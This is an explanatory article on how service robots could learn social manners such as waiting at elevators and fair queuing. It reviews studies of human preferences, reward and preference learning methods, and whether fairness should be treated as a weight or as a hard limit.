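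According to *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, NAVER LABS Europe's overview of the research, participants in the second experiment liked a robot to wait in the same visible spot every time, but also wanted it to adapt when circumstances changed. They wanted it to make its intentions clear in good time, especially if it was going to go first. The overview gives no sample sizes or percentages for any of these studies, so it is unclear how many people had these preferences or how strong they were.

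Naver's researchers also tried to replace speech with movement. Their robot yields by rolling slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights, and claims priority by rolling slowly forwards with an alert sound and a light pointing in its direction of travel. Most participants understood both signals. They considered rolling backwards polite. Rolling forwards made things faster but seemed more aggressive, and they thought only urgency could justify it. Moon was working on a comparable signal in 2014. When her robot reached for the same object as a person, it made short, jerky movements that looked like hesitation.

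More recently, the laboratory has taught a program where the robot should stand while it waits. In *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025) trained the program on only 125 computer-generated lobby scenes. Experts marked the acceptable waiting areas in each scene twice, once for a robot that will yield and once for a robot that will go first. The slides for their conference talk list the norms they had in mind, such as keeping a suitable distance from people and not blocking the buttons. The list also includes "board as fast as possible", so efficiency is among the manners here too. The norms can conflict. For example, a robot that stays clear of the doors may be unable to see into the elevator.

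This program is better prepared for new situations than the PR2 was. Its input includes maps that show how well each spot in the lobby satisfies a norm, and these maps helped it perform on real scenes as well as generated ones. But it must be told whether to yield, and only then finds a suitable place to stand. The judgements also come from experts rather than the employees who will wait beside the robot, because labelling a scene takes about two minutes and requires knowledge of the norms, the robot and the service.

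When the researchers put the program on a real robot, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it would yield. When it tried to go first, its position alone was not always enough, and people expected a clearer signal to justify going ahead. When the robot paused for safety, some people mistook the pause for a change of mind and reclaimed their place.

### Why the answers differ

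Bystanders in Kim and colleagues' Korean study disliked a robot that went ahead of them. In Babel and colleagues' study, a majority in five of the six groups let a robot go first after it had spoken, and the sixth group split evenly. Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Kim and colleagues' robot cut in without a word, whereas Babel and colleagues' robot gave a reason and at least appeared to leave the choice to the participant. When it kept silent, most people in every group took the elevator themselves. The first result is also about opinions and the second about behavior, and someone can give way to a robot and still think it rude. Participants in both studies gave better ratings to a robot that let them go first.

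The findings conflict more on whether robots should talk. The Open Roboethics respondents wanted the robot with urgent mail to start a conversation, and a spoken request made Babel and colleagues' participants more willing to wait. Colombino and colleagues predict, but did not measure, that spoken announcements will become tiresome in an office where people meet robots every day. Repetition probably explains the difference, since a question that seems considerate once may become a nuisance after many encounters, and neither the survey nor the online experiment tested that. The studies do agree that a robot trying to go first should let people know, by voice or by some other signal.

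Findings also differ on whether a robot should follow the same rules as a person. Kim and colleagues found that bystanders penalise a robot for breaking the rules of a human queue, while respondents in Naver's 2022 survey distinguished between robots and humans on priority. Both could be true if people expect a robot to respect their place in line but see no need to respect the robot's. Babel and colleagues' comparison with a human courier suggests the same. The existing experiments can't confirm this because the person almost always reached the elevator before the robot. The exception is the South Korean robot that gave up its place, but nobody asked whether it had to.

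Urgency mattered to both the Open Roboethics respondents and Naver's participants, who accepted the step forward only in urgent cases. This gives some support to the idea of a trade-off, because people let the errand affect how much courtesy they demand. But Babel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less willing to help a robot even when they considered its task more urgent than their own. People may find it easier to give urgent mail priority in a survey than in a lobby while carrying shopping.

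None of these researchers varied the length of the delay. Babel and colleagues made participants wait 30 seconds, the customers in Kim and colleagues' study lost no time, and the Open Roboethics survey described the mail only as urgent or ordinary. To find out how long a delay people would accept to spare someone a rude act, a researcher would have to keep the scene the same and lengthen the delay until respondents changed their minds.

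## How can a weight be inferred from people's judgements?

Suppose a researcher ran such a survey, keeping the elevator scene the same and changing only how long the robot would be delayed. The result would be a list of percentages, such as the share of people who want the robot to yield when yielding delays it by one minute. But the robot needs weights, which researchers usually estimate by fitting a model of how people choose to the survey answers.

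### From percentages to a trade-off rate

The model starts with a score for each action. In the elevator scene, the robot's options differ only in delay and rudeness, so the score is a weighted sum of the two:

S = −(wₜt + wᵣr)

Here t is the delay in minutes, r is the number of rude acts, wₜ is the weight on one minute of delay, and wᵣ is the weight on one rude act. The minus sign is there because delay and rudeness are both harms. Yielding causes a delay of t minutes but no rudeness, so it scores −wₜt. Pushing in causes no delay but one rude act, so it scores −wᵣ. The advantage of yielding, A, is the first score minus the second, or wᵣ − wₜt.

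People don't always choose the action with the better score, but the model assumes that they do so more often the greater its advantage. The probability P that someone says the robot should yield is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−A))

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. If A is zero, P is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one and to 95% if A is three. This is the logistic choice model. For comparisons between two options, it is also known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952.

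Suppose 70% of people want the robot to yield when yielding delays it by one minute, and 50% when the delay is three minutes. An even split means both actions have the same score, so at three minutes A is zero and wᵣ equals 3wₜ. At one minute, A is the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is about 0.85. A also equals wᵣ − wₜ, which is 2wₜ. The weights are therefore about 0.42 per minute and 1.27 per rude act, and the trade-off rate is three minutes of delay for each rude act.

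The model also predicts answers to questions the researcher never asked. For a five-minute delay, A is about −0.85, so 30% of people would still want the robot to yield. If a further survey found only 10%, long delays would count for more than the model allows, and a single weight per minute would be too simple.

Two questions give only a rough estimate. If a hundred people answered each, the 95% range for the trade-off rate would be about 2.3 to 5.3 minutes.

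Now suppose that people answer carelessly, in a way that halves both weights, to about 0.21 and 0.64. The model then predicts these shares in favour of yielding:

| Delay | Original weights | Both weights halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | 60% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 30% | 40% |
| 9 minutes | 7% | 22% |

The answers move towards an even split, but people are still evenly split at three minutes. The trade-off rate and the robot's choices therefore stay the same. However, the researcher needs about four times as many respondents to estimate the rate equally well.

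In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) write the same model with a separate number, β, that multiplies every score and is low when answers are noisy. Halving β has the same effect as halving both weights, so a researcher cannot tell from comparisons alone whether people are careless or just don't feel strongly. This doesn't affect the trade-off rate, because β cancels out of the ratio.

Other kinds of carelessness do change the rate. If one respondent in ten always answered "yield" without reading the question, the estimate in the invented example would rise from three minutes to about three and a half. The model also treats disagreement as noise, although the 30% who want the robot to push in after one minute may be a group with a different rate.

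### Ratings, sliders and demonstrations

Many studies of robot manners collect ratings instead of comparisons, as Kim and colleagues did at the elevator. Baur and colleagues assume that a person's impression of a behaviour is its score plus some noise, and that thresholds divide the range of impressions into grades. A behaviour gets a five if the impression lies between the thresholds for a five and a six. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so going from three to four may take a much larger improvement than going from five to six. The program estimates the thresholds together with the scores. But if it uses one set of thresholds for everyone, it treats a generous rater's five the same as a strict rater's.

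A slider lets people show how much better they find one option. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) assume that the slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the difference between the two scores, until it reaches the end of the bar. Suppose someone moves the slider halfway towards "yield" when the delay is one minute, and a quarter of the way when it is two. The advantage of yielding has halved, so wᵣ − wₜ is twice (wᵣ − 2wₜ), which is true only if wᵣ is 3wₜ, a rate of three minutes. In plain comparisons, the same person would have said "yield" both times, and the researcher would know only that the rate is above two minutes.

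Real people answer less exactly than simulated ones. In two online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, Wilde and colleagues asked people to teach a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, how to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos that differed in the drink, the position of a pan, the path around it, and the height and speed of the movement. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers better than ten comparisons did, though the later questions also used sliders. Participants did not like the movements learned from sliders significantly more than those learned from comparisons. They also found comparisons easier and did not consider the slider more expressive. From pilot trials, the researchers set the noise in people's answers at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in their simulations. The researchers suspect that their model of how people use a slider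 is inaccurate.

Weights can also be inferred from demonstrations, without asking people any questions. Gao and colleagues' robot learned its behaviour from a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to find the reward, or the weights, that would explain examples of behaviour. The usual method applies the logistic idea to every step of a demonstration. It assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to take an action the more total reward they can expect from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If a human courier usually lets people board first when the next elevator is a minute away, but rarely when it is ten minutes away, the program can infer a trade-off rate between courtesy and delay.

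The program relies on the assumptions that the courier is good at getting what they want and that the robot should have the same goals. The second assumption is doubtful for manners. In Babel and colleagues' elevator study, people were more willing to give way to an imagined human courier than to the robot, so a robot that pushed in as often as the courier might do so more often than people would like.

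### Choosing the next question

The robot can learn more from some questions than from others. Suppose a person's rate is between zero and sixteen minutes and they always answer consistently. Either answer to a question about an eight-minute delay rules out half the range, and four questions that each halve the remaining range are enough to determine the rate to within a minute. The robot would learn almost nothing by asking about a thirty-second delay, because the answer would probably be "yield".

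Since real answers are noisy, Wilde and colleagues tested two ways for a robot to choose its questions. The first maximises information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but which the person can answer easily. The second maximises regret. The robot shows two behaviours, each ideal for a different plausible user, and picks the pair for which mistaking one user for the other would do the most harm. For example, if rates of two minutes and twenty minutes were both still plausible, it would show the behaviour that follows from each.

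Each method was tested with 284 simulated users in a simulated driving task with ten features. The score was how closely the proportions of the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. After twenty randomly chosen questions, comparisons reached 0.64 and sliders 0.75. With questions chosen for information gain, comparisons reached 0.77 and sliders 0.86. Choosing better questions helped about as much as replacing comparisons with sliders. Choosing questions by the regret method was less effective, at 0.67 for comparisons and 0.76 for sliders.

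In the study with 18 people, questions chosen for information gain also led to better predictions than random ones. Participants tended to prefer the robot's resulting movement too, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

### Combining kinds of feedback

Baur and colleagues study four kinds of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, in which a supervisor halts the robot once its mistakes have added up. In simulated grids of squares, demonstrations showed clearly what was good along the demonstrator's path but left much of the rest uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the program to overrate squares that were only on the way to somewhere else. Ratings identified the goal but little around it, and stops showed only what to avoid.

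To combine different kinds of feedback, the program looks for a reward that makes all of the feedback likely. For each candidate reward, it calculates the probability of each kind of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings, and multiplies these probabilities. Nobody has to decide by hand how much a rating should count relative to a demonstration, but the assumed noise in each kind of feedback now affects how much it counts. β cancels out when comparisons are the only input, but not when the program combines them with other feedback.

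The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best a program can do when it knows the true reward. Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best result in four of six tasks. Learning a separate reward from each kind and averaging them did much worse. In one grid world it scored 54.9, compared with 100 for learning from all four kinds together.

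Part of this advantage could come from having more feedback, so the researchers also ran the tests with a fixed total amount. Combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback in tasks with continuous movement, but in the worlds made of squares it was often better to use only one informative kind.

Combining kinds of feedback also protects against some wrong assumptions. When comparisons, ratings or stops did not behave as the program expected, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance in the two worlds that the researchers discuss in detail. When demonstrations were noisier than expected, it kept only 38 to 50%. This is a concern for manners, because human demonstrations may be a poor guide to how people want robots to behave. All the feedback in these tests was simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would handle real people's habits.

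### Considerations missing from the list

The model can learn weights only for considerations that someone has put into the score. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that people may consider features that the robot does not, and treat the resulting differences as noise.

A robot's score may leave out something that people care about a lot. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians' comfort depends on how smoothly a robot moves as well as how close it comes, whereas most research uses only the minimum distance. Suppose the score includes distance but not smoothness. If people compare a smooth pass with a jerky one at the same distance, the model has to predict that they will split evenly, even if everyone prefers the smooth pass.

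Longer lists of features help, but they also have gaps. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) scores a simulated robot's movements on five features: the distance it keeps from pedestrians, how far it makes them swerve, its progress, its smoothness and its collisions. These cover much of what matters on a sidewalk, but they omit whose turn it is at an elevator and what the robot says to the person waiting.

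The same paper questions the standard model of how people judge uncertain outcomes, in which a one-in-ten chance of a ten-minute delay is exactly as bad as a certain one-minute delay. People may instead count unlikely outcomes too heavily, or mind losses more than they value gains. The paper therefore uses simulated people, with and without such distortions, to test a program that estimates the distortions together with the weights.

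### Considerations that always occur together

Even a complete list isn't enough if two considerations always occur together. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

If the robot pushed in silently in every elevator scene that respondents saw, their answers would give only the combined weight on losing one's place and on the robot's silence. In the invented example, the 1.27 for a rude act might consist of 0.85 for the lost place and 0.42 for the silence. A robot that apologised first should then push in once the delay exceeded two minutes, but if it used the combined weight, it would wait until the delay exceeded three.

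Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how serious this problem can be. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. The larger cube was always red during training. A program that learned from comparisons judged 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers swapped the colours. When the program learned from camera images, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%, so its judgements were based mostly on colour.

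One proposed remedy is to ask people for a reason, such as "because the cube is larger". The program represents each movement as a list of numbers and turns the reason into a direction in the same mathematical space. It then has to explain the person's choice by how the two movements differ in that direction, and is penalized if other differences between them affect the score. When the program learned from two tasks, one with a larger red cube and one with a larger blue cube, its accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 82%, compared with 60% without reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason, accuracy was still 78%. Collecting more comparisons without reasons made little difference.

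A program supplied these reasons, and they were always correct. Real people may say only that the robot was rude, without making clear whether they meant that it pushed in or that it said nothing. A survey about manners can probably separate the two more easily through its questions, by showing some respondents a robot that pushes in and apologises, and others a robot that pushes in and says nothing.

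### Weights that depend on the situation

A rate that people choose for urgent parcels may be wrong for routine mail. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) suggest a method that takes less work than running a new survey for each kind of errand. They separate a person's general priorities from how much a particular consideration matters in a given situation. In their example, a kitchen robot can pass over a stove freely when it is off but should keep its distance when it is hot. The person values safety over speed in both cases, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

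To learn this, the robot shows people two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single consideration, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the right answer is that the robot respects it equally in both, however close it comes. The robot uses the answers to rescale that consideration before it applies any weights. At the elevator, it could learn how much less a delay matters for routine mail without asking people to judge again how rude it is to push in.

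In tests with simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, in addition to its questions about single considerations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Participants thought the learned versions matched their wishes significantly better than the version that ignored the situation. The ratings improved between 25 and 50 questions, then levelled off.

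Six of the 12 participants shared a general preference about the robot's distance from the person, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and five had variations of their own. A household robot could learn each person's version, but a robot in an office lobby has to choose one way to behave towards everyone there.

### Norms that apply only in some situations

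Some situations change which norms apply. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a domestic robot that should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but need not when it enters the kitchen.

Their program uses demonstrations to learn a separate reward for the robot's task and for each norm, along with an activation function. This function takes the current situation and gives each reward a share, and the shares add up to one. For a cleaning robot outside an occupied bathroom, privacy might get 0.9 and cleaning 0.1, while in the kitchen cleaning might get 1 (again, these numbers are invented). The robot then acts on the weighted sum of the rewards, or only on the reward with the largest share.

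The main benefit is speed. If each of ten guests at a party might want a drink, there are 1,024 possible situations, and a conventional program has to plan for all of them. With this approach, the work grows in proportion to the number of norms instead.

Guo and colleagues tested their program in two simulations, neither of which was the bathroom example. In one, a robot waiter at a cocktail party heads for the kitchen, serves guests who want something and avoids disturbing those who don't. In the other, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should approach a supply point only if the runner stops there. The program learned from 500 generated demonstrations in each simulation, and the researchers compared it with three established methods of inverse reinforcement learning.

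With a single guest, all four methods learned to serve the guest whenever necessary. With a single supply point, two of the three established methods never learned to stay away when the runner didn't need help, and with five guests or supply points they took too long to run. The third, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, did as well as the new method at the party but was worse at helping the runner. It was faster than the new method at the sizes tested, although its running time rose more steeply with the number of guests.

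These results show that a program can recover norms from the behaviour of another program that already follows them, but people's demonstrations would be less consistent. The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the situation, which is often false for manners. For example, a robot that enters an occupied bathroom may make the person leave. A program that ignored this effect could infer that the privacy norm no longer applies and that the robot is free to clean.

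### A navigation system with adjustable manners

A robot that has learned people's trade-off rate must also be able to act on it. Many navigation programs have one fixed style, and changing it means adjusting weights by hand or retraining the program. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a program with four settings that an operator can change while the robot is in use. The settings control how much distance the robot keeps from people, on which side it passes them, how readily it yields, and how strongly it avoids moving through groups. Each runs from −1 to 1. For all but the passing side, higher values mean more considerate behaviour and lower ones favour efficiency.

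The program is a diffusion model, which starts with a random path and gradually turns it into a sensible one. It learned from paths that another program generated, each illustrating a single setting. A separate step then adjusts the chosen path to suit the robot's physical limits and the obstacles around it, or stops the robot if no acceptable path is found.

The researchers first compared the program with ten others in 500 random crowd scenes. With all settings at zero, it reached its goal in 99% of them, in 10.2 seconds on average, and spent 6.7% of the time within about 1.2 metres of someone. The next fastest program took 10.3 seconds but came that close 12.6% of the time. The program that came that close least often, 4.8% of the time, took 11.2 seconds. By changing only the distance setting, the researchers could get a range of compromises between speed and personal space, which they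 report were better than those of any of the fixed programs.

In another 500 scenes, such as corridors and head-on encounters, they changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | What they measured | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Average distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 2.38 m | 3.28 m |
| Yielding | Time spent less than 1.5 seconds from contact | 1.03% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
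| Yielding | Time spent in a pedestrian's path | 3.00% | 2.31% | 0.58% |
| Groups | Time spent between people walking together | 20.00% | 17.97% | 7.54% |

The robot had no collisions in these scenes, but it ran out of time more often when it kept a greater distance, in 5% of scenes at the highest setting and none at the lowest. The simulated pedestrians never reacted to the robot. The researchers also ran the program on a real wheeled robot, where different settings visibly changed its behaviour, but they did not report how people rated it.

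Schaible and colleagues show which compromises a robot can offer but don't establish which one people want. A researcher could show people pairs of videos with different settings, use the logistic model to estimate how many seconds of delay they would accept for a given reduction in crowding, and choose the distance setting accordingly.

Choosing all four settings this way, one at a time, would be riskier because they affect each other. When the robot was set to avoid groups as much as possible but keep as little distance as possible, it spent 17.2% of the time between people walking together, more than twice as much as with the group setting alone. People who asked for both would get a robot that mostly failed to meet one of their requests, so the survey would also have to show them combinations of settings.

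## Is fairness one more weight, or a limit?

Suppose three customers come to a robot at a service counter within seconds of each other. Customer A asks first, for a job that takes six minutes. B and then C ask for jobs that take one minute each. The robot can serve them in order of arrival, or it can do the shortest jobs first:

| | In order of arrival | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes after | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
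| B finishes after | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| C finishes after | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Longest time | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |

Doing the shortest jobs first saves ten minutes in total. B and C each leave six minutes sooner, and A leaves two minutes later. The last person finishes after eight minutes in either order, so a rule that protects the worst-off person doesn't favor one order over the other. The norm of queuing favors serving A first, because A asked first.

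"Fair" could mean different things here. Fairness as order means first come, first served, and a robot that cuts in at an elevator violates it. Fairness as equal treatment means everyone does about equally well. A is also fairer in this sense, since the three customers finish within two minutes of each other when served in order of arrival, but up to seven minutes apart if the shortest jobs go first. Fairness as care for the worst-off depends only on the worst result any person gets, which here is the same either way.

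Equal treatment and care for the worst-off both depend on what the robot measures. Suppose it counts only the time each person waits before it starts their job. The longest wait is then seven minutes, for C, if the robot serves people in order of arrival, but only two minutes, for A, if it does the shortest jobs first. Both kinds of fairness now favour serving B and C first. A designer may choose a measure without noticing that the choice also decides who goes first. Under the queuing norm, the order is the same with either measure.

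Care for the worst-off matters more when customers keep coming. If someone with a one-minute job arrived every minute, a robot that always did the shortest job first would never get to A.

### Choosing for other people

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) studied which kind of fairness people apply when they make a decision for others. Participants chose one drink for two hotel guests, using a table that showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one of these tables, four different rules each favour a different drink:

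| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Rule that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | Smallest gap between the guests |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | Best result for the worse-off guest |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | Highest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | Highest score for any one guest |

Each participant made 20 such choices. The researchers recruited five groups of 33 to 36 people online in the United States. One group chose as if they were the hotel's manager. Three groups chose what a robot manager should serve to guests who were friends, strangers or people with no stated relationship. The fifth group imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which, a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance".

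To find out which rule people followed, the researchers scored each drink by a weighted sum of the four rules. They estimated each participant's weights with a four-option version of the logistic choice model.

Of the people who chose as the manager, 83% gave the most weight to care for the worse-off guest. With a robot manager, the figures were 63% for unspecified guests, 71% for strangers and 83% for friends. The figure was 48% among people who might be either guest, and more of them followed the highest total or the highest single score. Some of these participants seemed to treat the choice as a gamble. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant overall. Gates and colleagues still think the last group's position may be the closest to real life, where most people are recipients, and it is certainly closer to that of a robot's customers.

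Two more groups, of 24 and 21 people, chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. They mostly seemed to keep a running total for each guest. In the example above, serving the second drink twice gives the guests 10 and 16 points, while serving the third and fourth drinks once each gives them 16 and 13. The mixture leaves the worse-off guest with 13 points instead of 10, although neither drink in it would be the best for the worse-off guest if only one were served. Similarly, a robot that meets the same office workers every day could let someone go first on Tuesday because others had overtaken them on Monday.

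The drinks task leaves out much of what makes the counter difficult. It has only two guests, neither of whom arrived first, and both would get some enjoyment from every drink. Participants also know exactly how much each guest would enjoy each drink, which a robot would have to estimate.

Other experiments have had different results. Gates and colleagues discuss a 1984 experiment in which Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% chose the division that was best for the worse-off person. When the fruit was a matter of taste, only 28% did, and 35% chose the highest total. So people might want a robot to protect the worst-off customer when it delivers medicine, but care more about total waiting time when it delivers coffee.

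### Sharing out the work

A robot that assigns jobs to co-workers can also be unfair. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) wrote a formula for fair assignments, tested it, and then replaced it.

Their participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery. In each of eight rounds of up to 30 seconds, a simulated robot assigned one type of cookie to the participant and one to a teammate. Letter cookies were quick to decorate because people could drag whole letters into place, while square cookies were slow because each letter had to be built by clicking on boxes. The cookies also had themes, such as a local football team or its rival, so people had preferences as well as skills. The teammate was a program whose skills and preferences the researchers had chosen, though participants thought it was a person in the next room.

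The first "fair" algorithm tried to equalise how skilled teammates were at their assigned tasks and how much they liked them, without considering how many cookies the team would finish. Six people worked with this robot and with one that considered only efficiency. The formula predicted that participants would rate the fair robot seven out of seven for fairness. They gave it 3.33, not much better than the 2.67 they gave the efficient robot.

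Equalising skill meant giving the more capable teammate fewer of the tasks they were best at, but Chang and colleagues conclude that capable people want more of these tasks. Earlier research had found that equalising skill matched people's idea of fairness, but those people judged the team from outside, as a supervisor would. As in the drinks task, people may judge fairness differently when the decision affects them.

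For the second version, the researchers turned to the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity. It considers a distribution fair when the ratio between what people get out and what they put in is the same for everyone. Chang and colleagues measure what people get out by how much they like their assigned work, and what they put in by their skill. If one teammate's skill scores add up to 1.2 and the other's to 0.8, the first should get one and a half times as much work that they like. The robot then maximises

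R = 0.7E + 0.3(1 − F)

where E is efficiency and F is unfairness, both on a scale from zero to one. The trade-off rate follows from the two weights. Even going from the least fair assignment to the fairest can justify giving up at most 0.43 of efficiency, because 0.3 divided by 0.7 is about 0.43. The researchers set the 0.7 themselves, after reading earlier research in which people put the team's efficiency first but still cared about their own preferences.

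Seven new participants tried the second version. Each was the more capable member of the team and typically disliked the cookies they were best at. The efficient robot gave them those cookies in all eight rounds. The new robot gave them the cookies they preferred in an average of 3.57 rounds.

| | First study: efficient | First study: equal skill and preference | Second study: efficient | Second study: equity and efficiency |
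|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies finished per team | 24.55 | 19.23 | 16.30 | 14.45 |
| Fair overall | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fair about skills | 4.00 | 3.67 | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Fair about preferences | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.71 | 5.14 |

The second version's overall rating was 5.00, up from 3.33 for the first, but something other than the revision must explain most of the increase. The efficient robot's rating rose even more, from 2.67 to 4.86, although its algorithm had not changed. The participants and the teams were different, and the instructions now explained what each robot took into account, which may have made both robots seem fairer.

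The equity robot did better than the efficient one mainly on preferences. The researchers asked four participants which robot they would rather work with next, and two chose each. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and nobody in the second study played the less capable teammate. That person could well see equity differently, since the formula gives them less of the work they like.

### A waiter that adds up its tables

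In a restaurant, order of arrival is less obviously the right rule, because hot food gets cold while a table that wants the bill can wait a little. *Efficient Robot Planning for Achieving Multiple Independent Partially Observable Tasks* (Mohseni-Kabir, Veloso and Likhachev, 2020) describes a planner for a robot waiter that can serve tables out of order. At each step, the robot chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all its tables over the next few steps. It considers how long each action takes, how the tables' situations will change, and how satisfied the customers probably are, since it can't observe their satisfaction directly.

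Such a sum treats fairness as a weight rather than a limit, but it can still give the worst-off considerable protection. In the researchers' restaurant model, the penalty for leaving a very unsatisfied table waiting doubles with every step, reaching 1,024 after ten. For a slightly unsatisfied table, the penalty reaches only about 29, so one very unsatisfied table can count as much as 35 slightly unsatisfied ones.

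However, the model leaves out the queuing norm. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues assume that each table's satisfaction depends only on its own situation and what the robot does for it. In the model, customers who see a later party get its food first are no less happy than if they hadn't noticed. Without this assumption, the planner could not break the problem into small parts and solve it quickly. The researchers tested the planner only in a simplified simulation, so no real customers have said whether they would accept its choices.

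### Can enough speed buy any breach?

The counter robot could include the queuing norm in its sum by adding a penalty whenever a later customer overtakes an earlier one. Each time B or C overtakes A, the three customers save a combined five minutes. If the penalty is six minutes, the robot serves A first. But if A's job took ten minutes instead of six, each overtaking would save nine minutes, and the robot would serve B and C first.

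One objection to weights is that a large enough time saving can outweigh any breach of fairness. This doesn't seem bad for queues, since a shopper with a full cart often lets someone with a carton of milk go ahead. It is worse for some other norms. A robot with poor speech recognition might save time by serving customers with strong accents last, and it is hard to think of a saving that would justify this. A designer could set an enormous penalty for it, but a prohibition would be clearer.

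Another objection is that a weighted sum mixes norms with preferences. Suppose the robot learns a separate penalty for overtaking each customer, based on how annoyed that customer gets. If customer A never complains, the penalty for overtaking A will shrink, and the robot will make A wait more often than customers who do complain. A robot that uses weights can avoid this mistake if it learns one penalty from the whole community, based on what people demand of each other.

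Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, add that a robot with only a reward function can't explain its choices properly. If it serves B before A, it can report that this order had the higher total, but it can't report that it broke the queuing norm to follow another, because it has no separate record of either norm. They also point out that some norms depend on earlier events. A robot that considers only who is at the counter now can't determine who came first. This second objection to weights is weaker, since designers can add the order of arrival to the robot's description of the situation.

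### Learning obligations from shoppers

Scheutz and Little propose that a robot should first learn which actions are obligatory or permitted, and only then learn to do its task quickly. "Deontic" in their title means concerning duties and permissions. The program watches others do the task and applies a strict rule to each situation it sees:

- if everyone took the same action, that action is obligatory;
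- if people took different actions, all of those actions are permitted;
- if nobody took an action, it is forbidden.

The program then uses reinforcement learning to find an efficient way to do the task, but only where it has more than one permitted action.

They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 squares, where a shopper had to fetch a basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the program had found a single obligatory move for 278 of the 349 squares where a move was needed, so it had little left to learn. It fetched the basket almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learning program needed about 1,500 practice runs to do so reliably. In a full shopping trip, an ordinary program could break more than 50 norms in one early run, for example by bumping into shelves or getting too close to others. A program broke no norms when it could choose only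 from actions that norm-abiding shoppers had taken.

The program can also infer more general duties. It compared two shopping trips with different lists, looked for places both shoppers had visited, and checked what had changed between them. From this it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

The rule for obligations is too broad. If every shopper passes a shelf on the left because it is quicker, the program will label this an obligation. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the program labels obligatory may simply be the best one available. A weighted sum can mix norms with preferences, and this method can mix them with efficient habits. A robot at the seaside kiosk would make this mistake if it treated eating ice cream as a norm.

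At a service counter, the program could also make the opposite mistake. If employees always served people in order of arrival, it would correctly treat this as an obligation. But suppose one employee once served a customer out of turn because the customer had a train to catch, and the program's description of the situation didn't include the train. The program would then treat both orders as permitted, and the robot could serve the shortest job first all day.

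The supermarket experiment also relies partly on weights. The simulated shopper that demonstrated the walk to the baskets had learned from a reward function that deducted one point for each step and 50 for each broken norm. In a store of 19 by 23 squares, breaking a norm would rarely save 50 steps, so the weight worked much like a limit. The experiment shows that a program can extract obligations from consistent behaviour, but that consistency came from a weighted sum, and real shoppers are less consistent. The simulation also checked for twelve kinds of violation, from shoplifting to blocking the exit, but none concerned whose turn it was at the checkout.

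The method also assumes that every action succeeds. If a customer nudged the robot onto a square where no demonstrator had been, the program would treat that square as forbidden and could not determine how to leave it. Scheutz and Little suggest that the more general duties, or background knowledge about the task, might help.

### When limits conflict

The usual objection to treating fairness as a limit is that limits also conflict, as Wilson and colleagues argued about lists of prohibitions. Suppose the counter robot must serve people in order of arrival and must also start on everyone's job within five minutes. If it serves A first, B and C wait six and seven minutes, but serving them before A breaks the queuing norm, so no order satisfies both rules.

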